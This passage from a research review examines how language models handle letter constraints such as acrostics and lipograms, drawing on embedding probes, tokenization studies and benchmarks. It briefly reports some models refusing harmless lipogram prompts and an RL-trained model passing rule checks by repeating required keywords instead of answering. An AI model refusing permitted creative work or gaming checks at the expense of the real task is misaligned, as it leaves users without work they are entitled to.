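and gave GPT-J the altered embedding $x'$ in place of $x$. With $k=1$, this removes the part of the embedding that lies along $w$, and with $k=2$ it reverses that part. Removal did surprisingly little, as GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5% of the tokens sampled. One reason may be that most embeddings point slightly away from the directions for all the wrong letters, so a token with nothing left along the right direction can still be closest to it.

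Reversal had more effect. GPT-J got 25.2% of the first letters wrong, and 91% of its wrong answers were other letters of the same token, most often the second. For the token *hatred*, reversal removed information about its spelling but not its meaning. GPT-J gave its first letter as "a" at $k=2$, but still defined it as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" up to $k=10$.

MW and JB also added the direction for a random wrong letter to each of 100 tokens, trying three letters per token. GPT-J named the added letter in about 94% of the 300 trials, and in 98% when they corrected for differences in the directions' lengths. Larger additions worked almost every time but damaged the definitions.

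These changes are much stronger evidence than the probes alone because they show that the first-letter directions influence the model's answer, not just that the information is present. The directions can't be the whole mechanism, though, because GPT-J still answered c for *contact* at $k=29$, the largest value tested.

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* suggests that embeddings hold less information about letters. It tests single lowercase tokens of at least five letters in four models of about 7 billion parameters, and it scores each probe on tokens held out from its training. Linear probes failed. Small neural networks recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time in the three models with large vocabularies, but their accuracy fell steadily with each later letter. In the fourth model, Amber-6.7B, they did much worse even on the first letter.

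The disagreement may come from differences between the models, but the scoring also differs. MW and JB scored their probes on the whole set of tokens, which would include any used to train the probes, so the 98.7% could be too high. The experiments with altered embeddings are less exposed to this problem because GPT-J, not a probe, produces the answer.

If the embeddings hold little beyond the first letter, a model that spells well must get the other letters from elsewhere. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* uses a probe at each layer while a model is writing "t o k e n", trying to predict each letter from the activations just before it. The probe's accuracy is moderate in the early layers, usually falls in the middle ones, then rises sharply at what the paper calls a breakthrough layer. In LLaMA3-8B, this layer is a little less than halfway through the network. In three of the four models,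 the breakthrough layer also draws most heavily on the token being spelled, which suggests that the model retrieves the letters at about that point.

Some of the later accuracy is expected. A probe should find the letter in the last layers, which are about to produce it, and an n is easy to guess once a model has written t, o, k and e. The paper also switches off the 100 neurons that contribute most to each letter position in LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy falls only slightly without the neurons for the first or second letter, and more without those for later letters. These neurons therefore contribute to spelling, but the experiment does not show that they do anything when the model writes ordinary prose.

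In these experiments, the model assembles the later letters of one word because the prompt asks it to spell that word. To write a lipogram, the model needs information about the later letters of every likely next word, without being asked to spell any of them.

How letter information gets into the embeddings is less clear. Kaushal and Mahowald point to variation in tokenization. A tokenizer may keep one word whole but split a related word into smaller pieces, and a model that learns to treat the two alike gets indirect evidence about the letters they share. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, still treat the mechanism as an open question and study it by training models with controlled datasets or tokenizers.

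### From words to initials, and from initials to words

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) traces a letter task through the whole of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" and examined how it produced the L. They made up the acronyms from random nouns so that the model could not have memorised them.

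They used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes. They patched GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, they took a head's activation from a run in which *Tandem* replaced *Lender*. If inserting it weakened the model's preference for L, that head was carrying relevant information.

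García-Carrasco and colleagues found that eight of the model's 144 attention heads are enough to predict the acronyms. When they replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average, the model did as well as before, or slightly better. Four of the eight, which they call letter mover heads, attend to the initial that comes next in the acronym and copy it.

The circuit also has to find the right word. When the researchers changed the letters already written from CK to BJ, the model got worse at predicting the third letter, so it evidently uses the previous letter to work out which word comes next. The first letter has none before it, and there the heads rely more on information about position in the text. A model writing an acrostic must similarly keep track of the rule it is following.

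But this circuit does not show how a model identifies letters inside tokens, because the researchers chose nouns that GPT-2's tokenizer splits right after the first letter, so that *Cane* becomes *C* and *ane*. Each letter the model needed was already a separate token, so it could find and copy the right one without working out how any token is spelled.

An acrostic then requires the reverse step, from an initial to a suitable word. The way a model scores its next token suggests how it could do this. At the end of a pass the model has a list of numbers $h$, and each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a list $u_v$ of its own. The token's score, before the model turns scores into probabilities, is $h \cdot u_v$. Adding a multiple $c$ of some direction $w$ to $h$ gives

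$$(h + c\,w)\cdot u_v = h \cdot u_v + c\,(w \cdot u_v).$$

If $w$ is a direction shared by tokens that begin with a, this one addition raises all their scores. *All* can still score higher than *Aardvark*, because $h$ still reflects the rest of the context. Subtracting a direction for the presence of e would lower the scores of words that contain e. In GPT-2, the lists $u_v$ are the embeddings themselves, so any letter information in the embeddings is also available for choosing words. Many larger models use a separate set of lists for output, which might hold more or less of this information.

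None of the experiments above shows a model choosing words in this way. GPT-J's probes were more accurate for a token's first letter than for letters anywhere in the token, so a model that did choose words this way, using similar directions, would choose words for acrostics more reliably than it avoided letters in lipograms.

A model that scores low at detecting letters may still be able to write a lipogram. GPT-J's embeddings held information that its answers failed to reflect, and a model might use that information more directly when choosing a word than when answering a yes-or-no question. The obvious test is to ask for a single word with a given letter property. In LMentry, an older benchmark that Xiong and colleagues describe, models have to produce words that contain a specific letter. A test for lipograms would require words without one.

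### How much does tokenization explain?

In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) used a much larger benchmark to test whether tokenization causes the failures. They sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a collection of ordinary text and asked seven models four kinds of question about them. Two were about counting (how many times a character appears, and how many different characters there are) and two were about position (where a character first appears, and where it last appears). The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell out the string first.

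On average, the models counted a given character correctly 77.3% of the time, but located its first appearance only 43.6% of the time and its last appearance 32.4% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 89.5%, 64.7% and 63.1% on the same tasks. Uzan and Pinter then checked whether correct answers correlated with how the tokenizer had split the string.

Whether the tokenizer left a word whole or split it made little difference to how well models counted a character in it. The average correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens was −0.048, and for the average length of the tokens it was −0.136. The correlation with the number of times the character appeared was stronger, at −0.307. Counting is relevant to lipograms because the count of the banned letter has to be zero.

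Tokenization appears to matter more in the position tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the character (−0.245 for first appearances and −0.259 for last ones). Letters are apparently harder to locate inside longer tokens. Token length has the strongest correlation for only two of the seven models on each task, although Uzan and Pinter's summary presents it as the strongest factor in the position tasks. Even for GPT-4o, it accounts for less than 7% of the variation between right and wrong answers.

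Among the letter constraints, position inside a word matters mainly for the telestich.

These correlations have a more basic limit, which is that they only compare strings that a tokenizer cut in different ways. In every case the model received tokens rather than letters. If hiding the letters harmed all strings about equally, the correlations would be close to zero even if tokenization were the main cause. Comparing kinds of text can also mislead, because tokenizers cut English words and random strings differently. *SyntaxBench* (2026) finds that this difference accounts for behaviour on random strings that researchers usually attribute to unfamiliarity.

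A better test makes the letters visible to the model. Edman and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with Llama 3.3. In the first, they forced the tokenizer to feed the model English one byte at a time, which meant one letter at a time because each ordinary English letter is a single byte. In the second, they replaced each English letter with an Amharic character, which the tokenizer splits into bytes anyway.

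| Llama 3.3 70B, percent correct | Ordinary English | English in bytes | English in Amharic characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word out | 99.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Detect a letter | 75.7 | 82.8 | 98.6 |
| Insert a letter | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |

With the disguised words, the model did the letter tasks almost perfectly, so it could detect and insert characters in general. Making the letters visible helped much less on its own. Edman and colleagues suspect that the model is biased toward real words and that this bias disappears when it no longer recognises the text as English. Xiong and colleagues saw errors of this kind, such as a model writing *movies* when asked to produce *moviesq*. The comparison is imperfect because Llama had rarely seen English in single bytes and sometimes produced garbage in response. Still, a bias toward real words would do little harm in an acrostic or a lipogram,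 which should contain real words anyway. The very low scores for inserting letters therefore probably make models look less prepared for constrained writing than they are.

Byte-level models avoid the mismatch because they read and write bytes, either from the start of training or after a conversion. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models that read ordinary tokens detected letters in CUTE with 67% to 79% accuracy, while their byte-level counterparts reached 99% to 100%. When inserting letters, the token-based models scored 17% to 32% and the byte-level models 99% to 100%. Differences this large would be hard to explain if tokenization were irrelevant.

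Other byte-level models show smaller gains. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converts a 27-billion-parameter model to bytes, which raises letter detection from 83.8% to 94.0% and insertion from 21.2% to 44.2%. *Bolmo* (2025) converts Olmo 3 to bytes and also gives the original model the same amount of further training on the same data. The original scored 56.9 on CUTE before the further training and 72.9 after it, while the byte-level version scored 78.6. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without any change to the tokens. Exercises in the style of CUTE made up only about 0.04% of the training data but probably account for much of the improvement.

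In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model, which has direct access to the letters, spelled better than a comparable token-based one (97.3% against 91.5%) but was worse at detecting letters (59.8% against 66.7%). It also scored only 61.3% at detecting whole words in sentences, so the type of question may have been part of the problem. Architecture may matter too. This model groups bytes into larger units inside the network, and *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) finds that models that apply attention to single characters throughout do substantially better on CUTE than those that apply it mostly to words.

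Tokenization is therefore part of the explanation, but a model that sees every letter still has to learn how to use them. Byte-level models are a useful experimental control, though they face a different version of the writing problem. A byte-level model can open the second line of the CAT poem by writing *a* and then choose a word that starts with it. In a lipogram that bans *e*, it could write *t* and *h* without breaking the rule before reaching the banned letter in *the*. A token-based model with good letter knowledge can rule out *the* in a single choice, while a byte-level model has to look two letters ahead to avoid starting it.

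## How well do models keep letter constraints, and does a written plan help?

Recent language models almost always write ordinary acrostics correctly, but they fail at about half of lipograms and most terminal acrostics. These results come from the Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), a benchmark that Mariya Vasileva presents in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. She gave 15 models 4,527 prompts. Each prompt combines a request for a short text on some topic with one to twelve rules from a pool of 36 types, and a program checks whether the text obeys each rule. Wherever a model allowed it, she used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Random sampling, which can put a stray *the* in a lipogram, therefore rarely causes failures here.

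The table shows ten of the rules, with the percentage of texts that passed, averaged over the models.

| Rule | What the text must do | Passed as the only rule | Average over prompts with 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrostic | Spell a word with the first letters of its sentences | 99 | 50 |
| Forbidden word | Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Sentence initial | Begin every sentence with the same given letter | 93 | 48 |
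| Alphabetical order | Put the first words of its sentences in alphabetical order | 91 | 44 |
| Sentence bridge | Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86 | 30 |
| Word length | Keep every word within a range of lengths | 82 | 47 |
| Vowel ratio | Keep the ratio of vowels to consonants within a range | 81 | 64 |
| Lipogram | Avoid a given letter | 47 | 51 |
| Consonant clusters | Include, in every sentence, several words with three consonants in a row | 42 | 18 |
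| Terminal acrostic | Spell a word with the first letters of its sentences' last words | 39 | 20 |

Both kinds of acrostic require one sentence for each letter of the target word. The targets for the terminal acrostic are BRAVE, LIGHT, DREAM, SPARK and STORM, so a text passes only if all five sentences end correctly. A model that ended each sentence correctly 83% of the time would produce a passing text about 39% of the time ($0.83^5 \approx 0.39$). To pass 99% of five-letter acrostics that use first letters, a model would have to begin 99.8% of sentences correctly.

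Vasileva does not state how many trials each single-rule rate is based on, but the averages still limit how much the models can differ. If all 15 models wrote the same number of acrostics, even the weakest must have passed more than three quarters of them. The models could differ much more on the terminal acrostic. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, passed 98.4% of all single-rule prompts. If the 36 rule types came up equally often, it passed at least 42% of terminal acrostics, even if it failed no other type, and probably far more. Grok 4.1 passed 0.2% of terminal acrostics. The appendix presents that as a single-rule rate, but a percentage that small requires at least 400 trials, so it more likely covers prompts with any number of rules.

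Models fail acrostics much more often when the prompt contains other rules, partly because acrostics require counting sentences. Acrostic failures correlate at about 0.5 with failures of the rule that sets an exact number of sentences, because a text with one sentence too many breaks both rules. Most pairs of rules show almost no correlation. Adding rules hardly affects lipograms, and models still passed 45% of them when the prompt contained eight or more rules.

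### Where lipograms go wrong

By the usual ranking of letter frequencies, CSE's banned letters are i, n, s, h, r, d, l, c, u, m and w. The 47% would probably be much lower if the models had to avoid e.

Of the 5,267 failed lipograms, 989 were refusals rather than attempts, and failed because the model used the banned letter while explaining that it couldn't do the task. Another 210 failed because the model restated the rule, as in "I will avoid the letter r", which contains an r. The table shows how these counts varied across ten of the models. The counts are roughly comparable because all ten models received the same prompts, though about 9% of the responses from Claude 4.7 Opus are missing.

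| Model | Failed lipograms | Refusals | Attempts that used the letter | Median position of the first violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 50 | 8 | Too few to measure |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 0 | 76 | 24% of the way through |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 28 | 72 | 1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 189 | 1 | 156 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 56 | 144 | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 | 427 | 0 | 427 | 20% |
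| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 397 | 34 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 443 | 50 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 511 | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 3 | 566 | 1% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro had about as many total failures as Grok 4.1, but nearly all of theirs were refusals. They may have refused the hardest prompts, so we can't conclude that they would have succeeded if they had tried.

The violations come surprisingly early. In the 4,022 failed attempts, 71% of first violations fell in the first fifth of the text, and the median position was 8% of the way through. This is not what we would see if models applied the rule throughout and slipped now and then. Suppose the risk of a violation is the same at every point, and a text has $\lambda$ violations on average. Among texts with at least one, the share whose first violation comes within the first fraction $t$ of the text is

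$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

If 47% of texts have no violation, then $e^{-\lambda}=0.47$ and $\lambda$ is about 0.76. Under the formula, only 26% of first violations would then fall in the first fifth of the text, and the median first violation would come 41% of the way through. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.2 have medians close to this, though based on few cases, while the other models in the table do not.

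Vasileva concludes that models use the banned letter almost immediately or not at all, and that they do not gradually lose the rule. Her data support the second claim better than the first, since a median of 20% or 24% is hardly immediate. It is less clear why so many violations come early, because text written without regard to the rule would show the same pattern. About one in fourteen English letters is an i, so an ordinary sentence would contain one within its first few words.

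The topic may also cause early violations. One of CSE's sample prompts asks for an essay about renewable energy, a phrase that contains n, r, l and w. An essay usually names its topic in the opening sentence, so the most natural opening breaks the rule for four of the eleven letters. Some of the earliest violations are probably in the model's reasoning rather than its essay. The program scores only the text between two answer tags, but when a response lacks the tags, it scores everything, including any reasoning the model wrote first. About 27% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's responses lacked the tags, and reasoning that begins by discussing the rule is likely to contain the forbidden letter almost immediately.

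Models also break letter bans that conflict with a more concrete requirement. Some of CSE's prompts are deliberately impossible, such as one that bans e and requires the word *telephone*. In these direct conflicts, the 15 models included the required words 73% to 100% of the time and kept the letter ban 0% to 7% of the time. They still mostly avoided the letter elsewhere in their texts. But a model that puts a required word ahead of a letter ban will probably also break the ban occasionally for a word that its topic seems to require.

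### Harder letter rules

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark of 58 rule types written because models had become too familiar with the 25 in an older test, IFEval. Unlike CSE, it includes a rule that initials must cycle through the alphabet and a rule that allows only one type of vowel. Read strictly, the vowel rule is a lipogram on four vowels at once, as in "Sam had a black cat". Another rule forbids neighbouring words from sharing an initial. IFBench also asks for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters of the alphabet in order, in effect a 26-letter acrostic.

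GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, scored below 50% on the benchmark overall. Pyatkin and colleagues don't publish scores for single rules, and with 300 prompts for 58 types of rule, each score would be based on about five prompts. The closest published scores are for the "words" category, which contains most of the letter rules but also rules about syllables, repetition and keywords. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 7.0% in this category.

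The researchers then trained the same model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a program confirmed that its text obeyed the rules. Its score rose to 48.1%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which they trained to write out its reasoning before answering, reached 67.0%. None of the training rules came from IFBench, though a few were similar, such as making a letter appear an exact number of times. A model can therefore get much better at rules of this kind without training on the ones in the test. But the two models already differed before this training, so comparing their scores can't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

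GPT-4.1 rated how well the texts answered the underlying request, with the rule removed, and preferred those from before the training. In one extreme case, a prompt combined an arithmetic problem with required keywords, and the trained model just repeated the keywords over and over. A higher pass rate may therefore come partly from sacrificing the quality of the text, since nearly every letter rule is easier to follow when the text doesn't also have to be good.

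### Choosing words from seven letters

A simpler test is the *New York Times* puzzle Spelling Bee, which requires no prose. The player gets seven letters, one of them compulsory, and has to find words of at least four letters that use no others. With A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W compulsory, *wagon* counts but *along* does not. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 58 of these puzzles to seven models in 39 configurations. The puzzle directly tests whether a model can choose a word by its letters, but the model hardly needs to plan ahead of the current word because there is no sentence to continue.

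The puzzles have 47 solutions on average. The table shows each model's best F1 score, which combines the share of its words that were right with the share of the solutions it found. The budget is the number of tokens the model could use for reasoning.

| Model | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning | Best reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.048 | 0.187 | 16,000 tokens |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.059 | 0.235 | 4,000 tokens |
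| Qwen3 14B | 0.060 | 0.289 | 4,000 tokens |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.072 | 0.310 | 8,000 tokens |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.116 | 0.343 | 8,000 tokens |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.360 | 0.680 | 16,000 tokens |
| GPT-5-mini | Always reasons | 0.761 | High effort |

Reasoning helped every model that could run both with and without it, mainly by removing mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed about 38 words per puzzle without reasoning and 30 with it, yet its F1 nearly doubled. Averaged over the budgets, reasoning raised the share of Haiku's words that were correct by 41 percentage points and the share of solutions it found by 21 points.

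More reasoning did not always help. The two smallest Qwen3 models scored about the same at every token budget, and the 14B model got worse as its budget grew. The 30B model's score rose from 0.058 with 4,000 tokens to 0.310 with 8,000, then levelled off. It uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, which may be why it needed so many steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini kept improving up to the largest budget.

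Model family mattered more than size. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3's score by 83%, but both commercial models still scored about twice as high as the largest Qwen3. Nearly all of that gap came from the commercial models finding more words. With reasoning, Qwen3 32B got about 80% of its words right, close to GPT-5-mini's 89%, but it found only 23% of the solutions, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini.

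The repetition penalty that Tuck and Verma used with the Qwen3 models may have widened the gap. It lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, so a model that finds *wagon* while reasoning is less likely to write it again in its answer. The penalty might also explain why *papa*, *nana* and *loll* were among the words that models missed most often, because it would make repeated letters less likely whenever a model spells a word out. Tuck and Verma hypothesize that models rely too much on letter patterns that are common in ordinary text. Their most striking example is *data*, which 91% of human players found and 94% of the model attempts missed. This is less surprising given that the configurations together missed about 72% of all four-letter words.

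Tokenization seems to explain little of the difficulty. Longer words were much harder, and the configurations together found 27.5% of four-letter solutions but only 3% of those with ten letters or more. Within the Qwen3 family, which shares one tokenizer, the number of tokens in a word had no effect once the researchers controlled for its length in letters.

Tuck and Verma also report that no configuration ever listed a word containing a letter outside the seven. They conclude that models check letters flawlessly and have trouble only with finding words. If so, banning nineteen letters in a list of words is easier than banning one in an essay. That is possible, because a model making a list can leave out any word it is unsure of, while an essay needs articles, verbs and words for its topic. But the result is hard to reconcile with how badly similar models detect letters when they can't spell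 a word out first. Qwen3 4B listed only 2.9 words per puzzle without reasoning, although the prompt asked for as many as possible, and one table describes such counts as numbers of valid words. Words with forbidden letters may therefore have been discarded before scoring, which would leave no violations to find. I would not rely much on the reported absence of violations until someone checks the released code for such a step.

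### Plans, retries and room to write

Since reasoning helped so much with Spelling Bee, we might expect a plan to help with CSE's rules. Vasileva tested this by adding instructions to plan before writing, and compared the results with a control that had the same number of tokens available but no such instructions. She used Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Averaged over these models, the share of rules that a text obeyed when the prompt contained $k$ of them was about

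$$93.0\% \times 0.948^{k-1} \text{ without the plan and } 90.2\% \times 0.952^{k-1} \text{ with it.}$$

With five rules this gives 75% and 74%, and with ten rules 58% for both. Vasileva also measured how many rules it takes before fewer than half of a model's texts obey all of them. In her main results, this number was seven for GPT-5.5, six for Claude 4.7 Opus and three or fewer for twelve of the 15 models. Instructions to plan did not change the number consistently, and it fell for the strongest model. Of the three models told to plan, two did so every time and the third did so 56% of the time, so they had not simply ignored the instructions.

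Planning may still help with letter constraints. The test mixed all 36 types of rule, many of which have nothing to do with letters, so an improvement in terminal acrostics alone would barely have changed the average. At least two of the three models also reason before they answer, so the test probably compared one kind of planning with another. And a plan for an essay may set out its argument without specifying which words end its sentences. In Spelling Bee, reasoning apparently helped mainly by checking words that the model had already proposed.

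Checking also helped somewhat in CSE. When the same three models had to correct their own texts, the share of texts that obeyed every rule rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus.

Retries helped more, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent. Vasileva had GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick write five texts for each prompt and counted a success if any of them obeyed every rule. If a model passes with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, at least one of $N$ attempts passes with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. A model that passes a third of the time would therefore succeed about 87% of the time with five attempts, a gain of 53 or 54 points. The largest gains she observed were 22 to 24 points. Nearly all the texts were different from one another, so the models were failing in the same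 way with different wording. Retries and correction each let models handle one or two more rules.

The output limit made a bigger difference than the plan. Most models in CSE could write up to 4,096 tokens, including reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth of the 15 with that limit and second with 16,384. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was given the control condition's larger limit, without any instruction to plan, the number of rules at which it fell below the halfway mark rose from three to five. Some of these gains come from models having room to finish, since a model that uses all its tokens on reasoning never gets to the answer. A low score may therefore reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

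### Passing without implicit planning

Reasoning makes a success harder to interpret. Explicit planning is planning written out as text, in a draft or a chain of thought, before the final answer. Implicit planning happens in the model's internal activations and never appears as text. A terminal acrostic seems to require lookahead. But suppose that a model has to spell DREAM and first writes this list in its reasoning:

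> door, rain, evening, attic, moon

Once the endings are written down, the model can read them as it writes. Leading each sentence to its ending still takes some preparation, but the model no longer has to choose the ending while writing something else. It could also draft the whole text, notice that the third sentence ends in *night*, and replace it with one that ends in *evening*. The evaluation covers only the corrected version, so a mistake in the draft doesn't count.

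A model with enough tokens might not need lookahead. If it writes sentences without planning how they end and gets the right initial one time in twenty, fifty independent tries at a sentence will produce a suitable one 92% of the time. At ten tokens per try, five sentences take 2,500 tokens, which fits within CSE's usual limit, and the model would find all five endings about two times in three. With 16,384 tokens, it would almost never fail. This calculation ignores the tokens needed for checking, and the retries in CSE suggest that real attempts are far from independent. Still, such a model would easily beat the 39% average.

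An example from CSE shows how little we can infer from a pass about the process behind it. One rule requires the sentence lengths to form a palindrome, so the first sentence must have as many words as the last, the second as many as the second-to-last, and so on. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted seven sentences in its reasoning, counted their words, found errors and revised them. Its final text still failed, with sentences of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words. Llama 3.1 405B passed without any reasoning, by writing four sentences and then repeating the first three in reverse order.

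It therefore matters which models could reason before they answered. In the Spelling Bee study, the Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with and without reasoning, and GPT-5-mini always reasoned. The settings in CSE are less clear. Claude 4.7 Opus ran with extended reasoning, and both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro included reasoning in the text that the program scored. Vasileva doesn't report the settings of the other models. She describes the benchmark as a test of raw generation because the prompts contain no hints about how to proceed, but a model that reasons by default will do so without being told.

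All of these models now have successors, which probably write better terminal acrostics. Their success would be no easier to interpret, because a newer model may just be better at drafting and checking.

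## How can a failure to plan be told from a failure to know the letters?

A failed terminal acrostic looks the same whether the model didn't know the initials, lost track of the required letter, or reached the end of a sentence without a suitable word. To separate these causes, a tester has to vary the task's demand on one ability, hold the other demands constant, and see whether the pass rate changes. Five controls of this kind need no access to the model's internals.

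### Same letters, different place

The simplest control compares the ordinary acrostic with the terminal acrostic, which uses the same letters but needs more lookahead. A model that fails both probably has trouble with letters or with tracking the rule. A model that passes the ordinary acrostic but fails the terminal one can identify initial letters, so its failure should have another cause.

The models in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* passed 99% of ordinary acrostics and 39% of terminal ones when there was no other rule. Ignorance of initials can't explain the 60-point gap. The number of sentences can't either, because both rules require one sentence per letter.

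But lookahead is not the only remaining explanation. Ordinary acrostics are common in the text that models learn from, and terminal acrostics are presumably very rare, so a model may handle the unfamiliar rule badly even if it can look ahead. A tester could check this with a rule that is just as strange but needs little preparation, such as spelling the target with the first letters of the *second* words:

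> The sea was calm. An umbrella lay on the sand. By noon it was hot.

This spells SUN and requires looking ahead only one word, to write *An* before *umbrella*. If a model passes this test but fails terminal acrostics, unfamiliarity is a much weaker explanation for the failure.

The two tasks also differ slightly in how the model tracks the rule. In an ordinary acrostic, a full stop marks the point where the next letter is due, whereas in a terminal acrostic the model has to treat a word as the last one before it has written the full stop. Models usually followed the sentence-bridge rule, so they can identify a last word once they have written it, but that rule doesn't test whether they can tell in advance that a word will be last.

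### Same place, no letters

A tester can remove letter knowledge from the terminal acrostic by giving the model the last word itself. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of rules about words, sentences and paragraphs, includes tasks like this. One asks for two sentences that end in given words, such as *math* and *rock*. The required words come from Wikipedia, news articles and old books, so that every prompt has at least one natural solution.

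GPT-4 began sentences with a given word 100% of the time, but ended them with a given word only 40% to 60% of the time. The prompt contained the words, so the model did not have to know how to spell them. A model can therefore do much worse at the end of a sentence than at the start without having any difficulty with letters.

It could also be large enough to account for scores like those on the terminal acrostic. If the 40% to 60% refers to the rule with two sentences, GPT-4 ended each sentence correctly about 63% to 77% of the time. At that rate, it would get all of five endings right 10% to 28% of the time, which is below the 39% that newer models average on terminal acrostics. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones would do better, so this is only a check that the explanation is possible.

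The two tasks in *COLLIE* differ in more than position. The rule about beginnings specifies the same word for every sentence, while the rule about endings specifies a different word for each. A required word also leaves the model less freedom than a required letter. A sentence whose last word must start with *u* can end in *umbrella*, *uncle* or *university*, but ending a sentence in *rock* probably takes more preparation because no other word is allowed.

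The possible results are therefore not equally informative. If a model can end sentences in given words but fails terminal acrostics, it has passed the task that needs more lookahead, so its problem is probably finding words by their initials. If it fails both, the simplest explanation is a lack of lookahead, but it may also have trouble with letters. A better-matched comparison would give the model a list of permitted endings for each sentence, about as many as it would produce from the letter alone.

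### What a pass rate of 47% can hide

For a lipogram, the matching control is to ban words instead of a letter. The same 15 models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time and a forbidden letter 47% of the time. This gap could mean that the models can follow a ban but lack information about which words contain the letter.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. Assume that a text has 50 words and that the model breaks the ban at each word with an independent probability of 1.5%. The chance of a clean text is

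$$(1-0.015)^{50} \approx 0.47.$$

A model could be right about the letters in 98.5% of its words and still fail more than half of its texts. In 200-word texts, an error rate of 0.38% per word would produce the same failure rate. A low pass rate can therefore occur even when a model knows letters very well.

A forbidden word gives the model far fewer chances to go wrong. If a share $f$ of the words would naturally break the ban, and the model lets a share $q$ of those through, it passes a 50-word text with probability $(1-fq)^{50}$. The next table sets $q$ to 4% for every ban, so the model is equally reliable each time a word would break one. Balasubramanian and colleagues counted the share for e in *The Great Gatsby*. The other shares are rough or invented.

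| What the prompt bans | Share of words that would break the ban | Pass rate if the model avoids 96% of them | Pass rate if the model ignores the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter e | 37.5% | 47% | Practically 0% |
| A letter found in every fifth word | 20% | 67% | Practically 0% |
| *The*, *and* and *of* | 12% | 79% | 0.2% |
| A word that comes up once in a thousand words | 0.1% | 99.8% | 95% |

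With the same reliability, a model would score 47% when a common letter is banned and almost 100% when a rare word is banned. A model that ignored the ban on the rare word would still pass 95% of the time, so a score of 98% is hardly evidence that a model can follow a ban. The letters in the benchmark are less common than e. For a letter found in one word in five, a model would need to avoid only about 92% of the offending words to score 47%.

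A fair version of this control would ban a list of words that come up about as often as words with the letter do. One rule in *COLLIE* partly does this by requiring at least four sentences without *the*, *and* or *of*. A closer match to a ban on *e* would list a few hundred of the most common words that contain it. If a model avoided the listed words but failed when the prompt named only the letter, that would be strong evidence of a gap in its letter knowledge.

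Comparing failure rates across banned letters can help show whether a lack of lookahead is the cause. When Balasubramanian and colleagues extended their rewriting of *Gatsby* to other letters, with software enforcing the bans, they lost little of the meaning as long as the letter was no more common than u. English evidently offers enough ways to avoid such letters that a writer should rarely reach a dead end. Several letters in the benchmark, such as m and w, are about as uncommon as u. If models failed with w nearly as often as with i, a lack of lookahead would be a poor explanation.

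### Why early violations point to two kinds of text

The calculation above assumed that a model makes independent slips at a constant rate, but the first violations in the actual failures came too early to fit that assumption. By the earlier formula for first violations, texts would need to average about 6 violations each for 71% of first violations to fall in the first fifth, and about 9 for the median first violation to fall 8% of the way through. A text that averages 6 violations has a chance of only $e^{-6}$, or about one in 400, of containing none. If every text had that average, almost none would pass, but about half did.

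So there must be at least two kinds of text. Let $m$ be the share of texts in which the ban has little force, and let these average $\lambda_1$ violations while the rest average $\lambda_0$. Then

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-m)\,e^{-\lambda_0} + m\,e^{-\lambda_1}.$$

If $\lambda_1$ is 6 or more and $\lambda_0$ is close to zero, the pass rate is about $1-m$. It then measures how often the model applies the rule and depends little on how accurately the model judges single words.

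The pattern also appears within individual models, so it does not come only from combining good models with bad ones. Half of Grok 4.1's first violations came in the first 20% of the text, which would imply a little over 3 violations per text and a pass rate of about 4%. Judging by its number of failures, however, it passed at least a third of the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same calculation predicts a pass rate below 1%, but it passed at least a fifth of the time. Each model seems to have followed the rule in some texts and largely neglected it in others.

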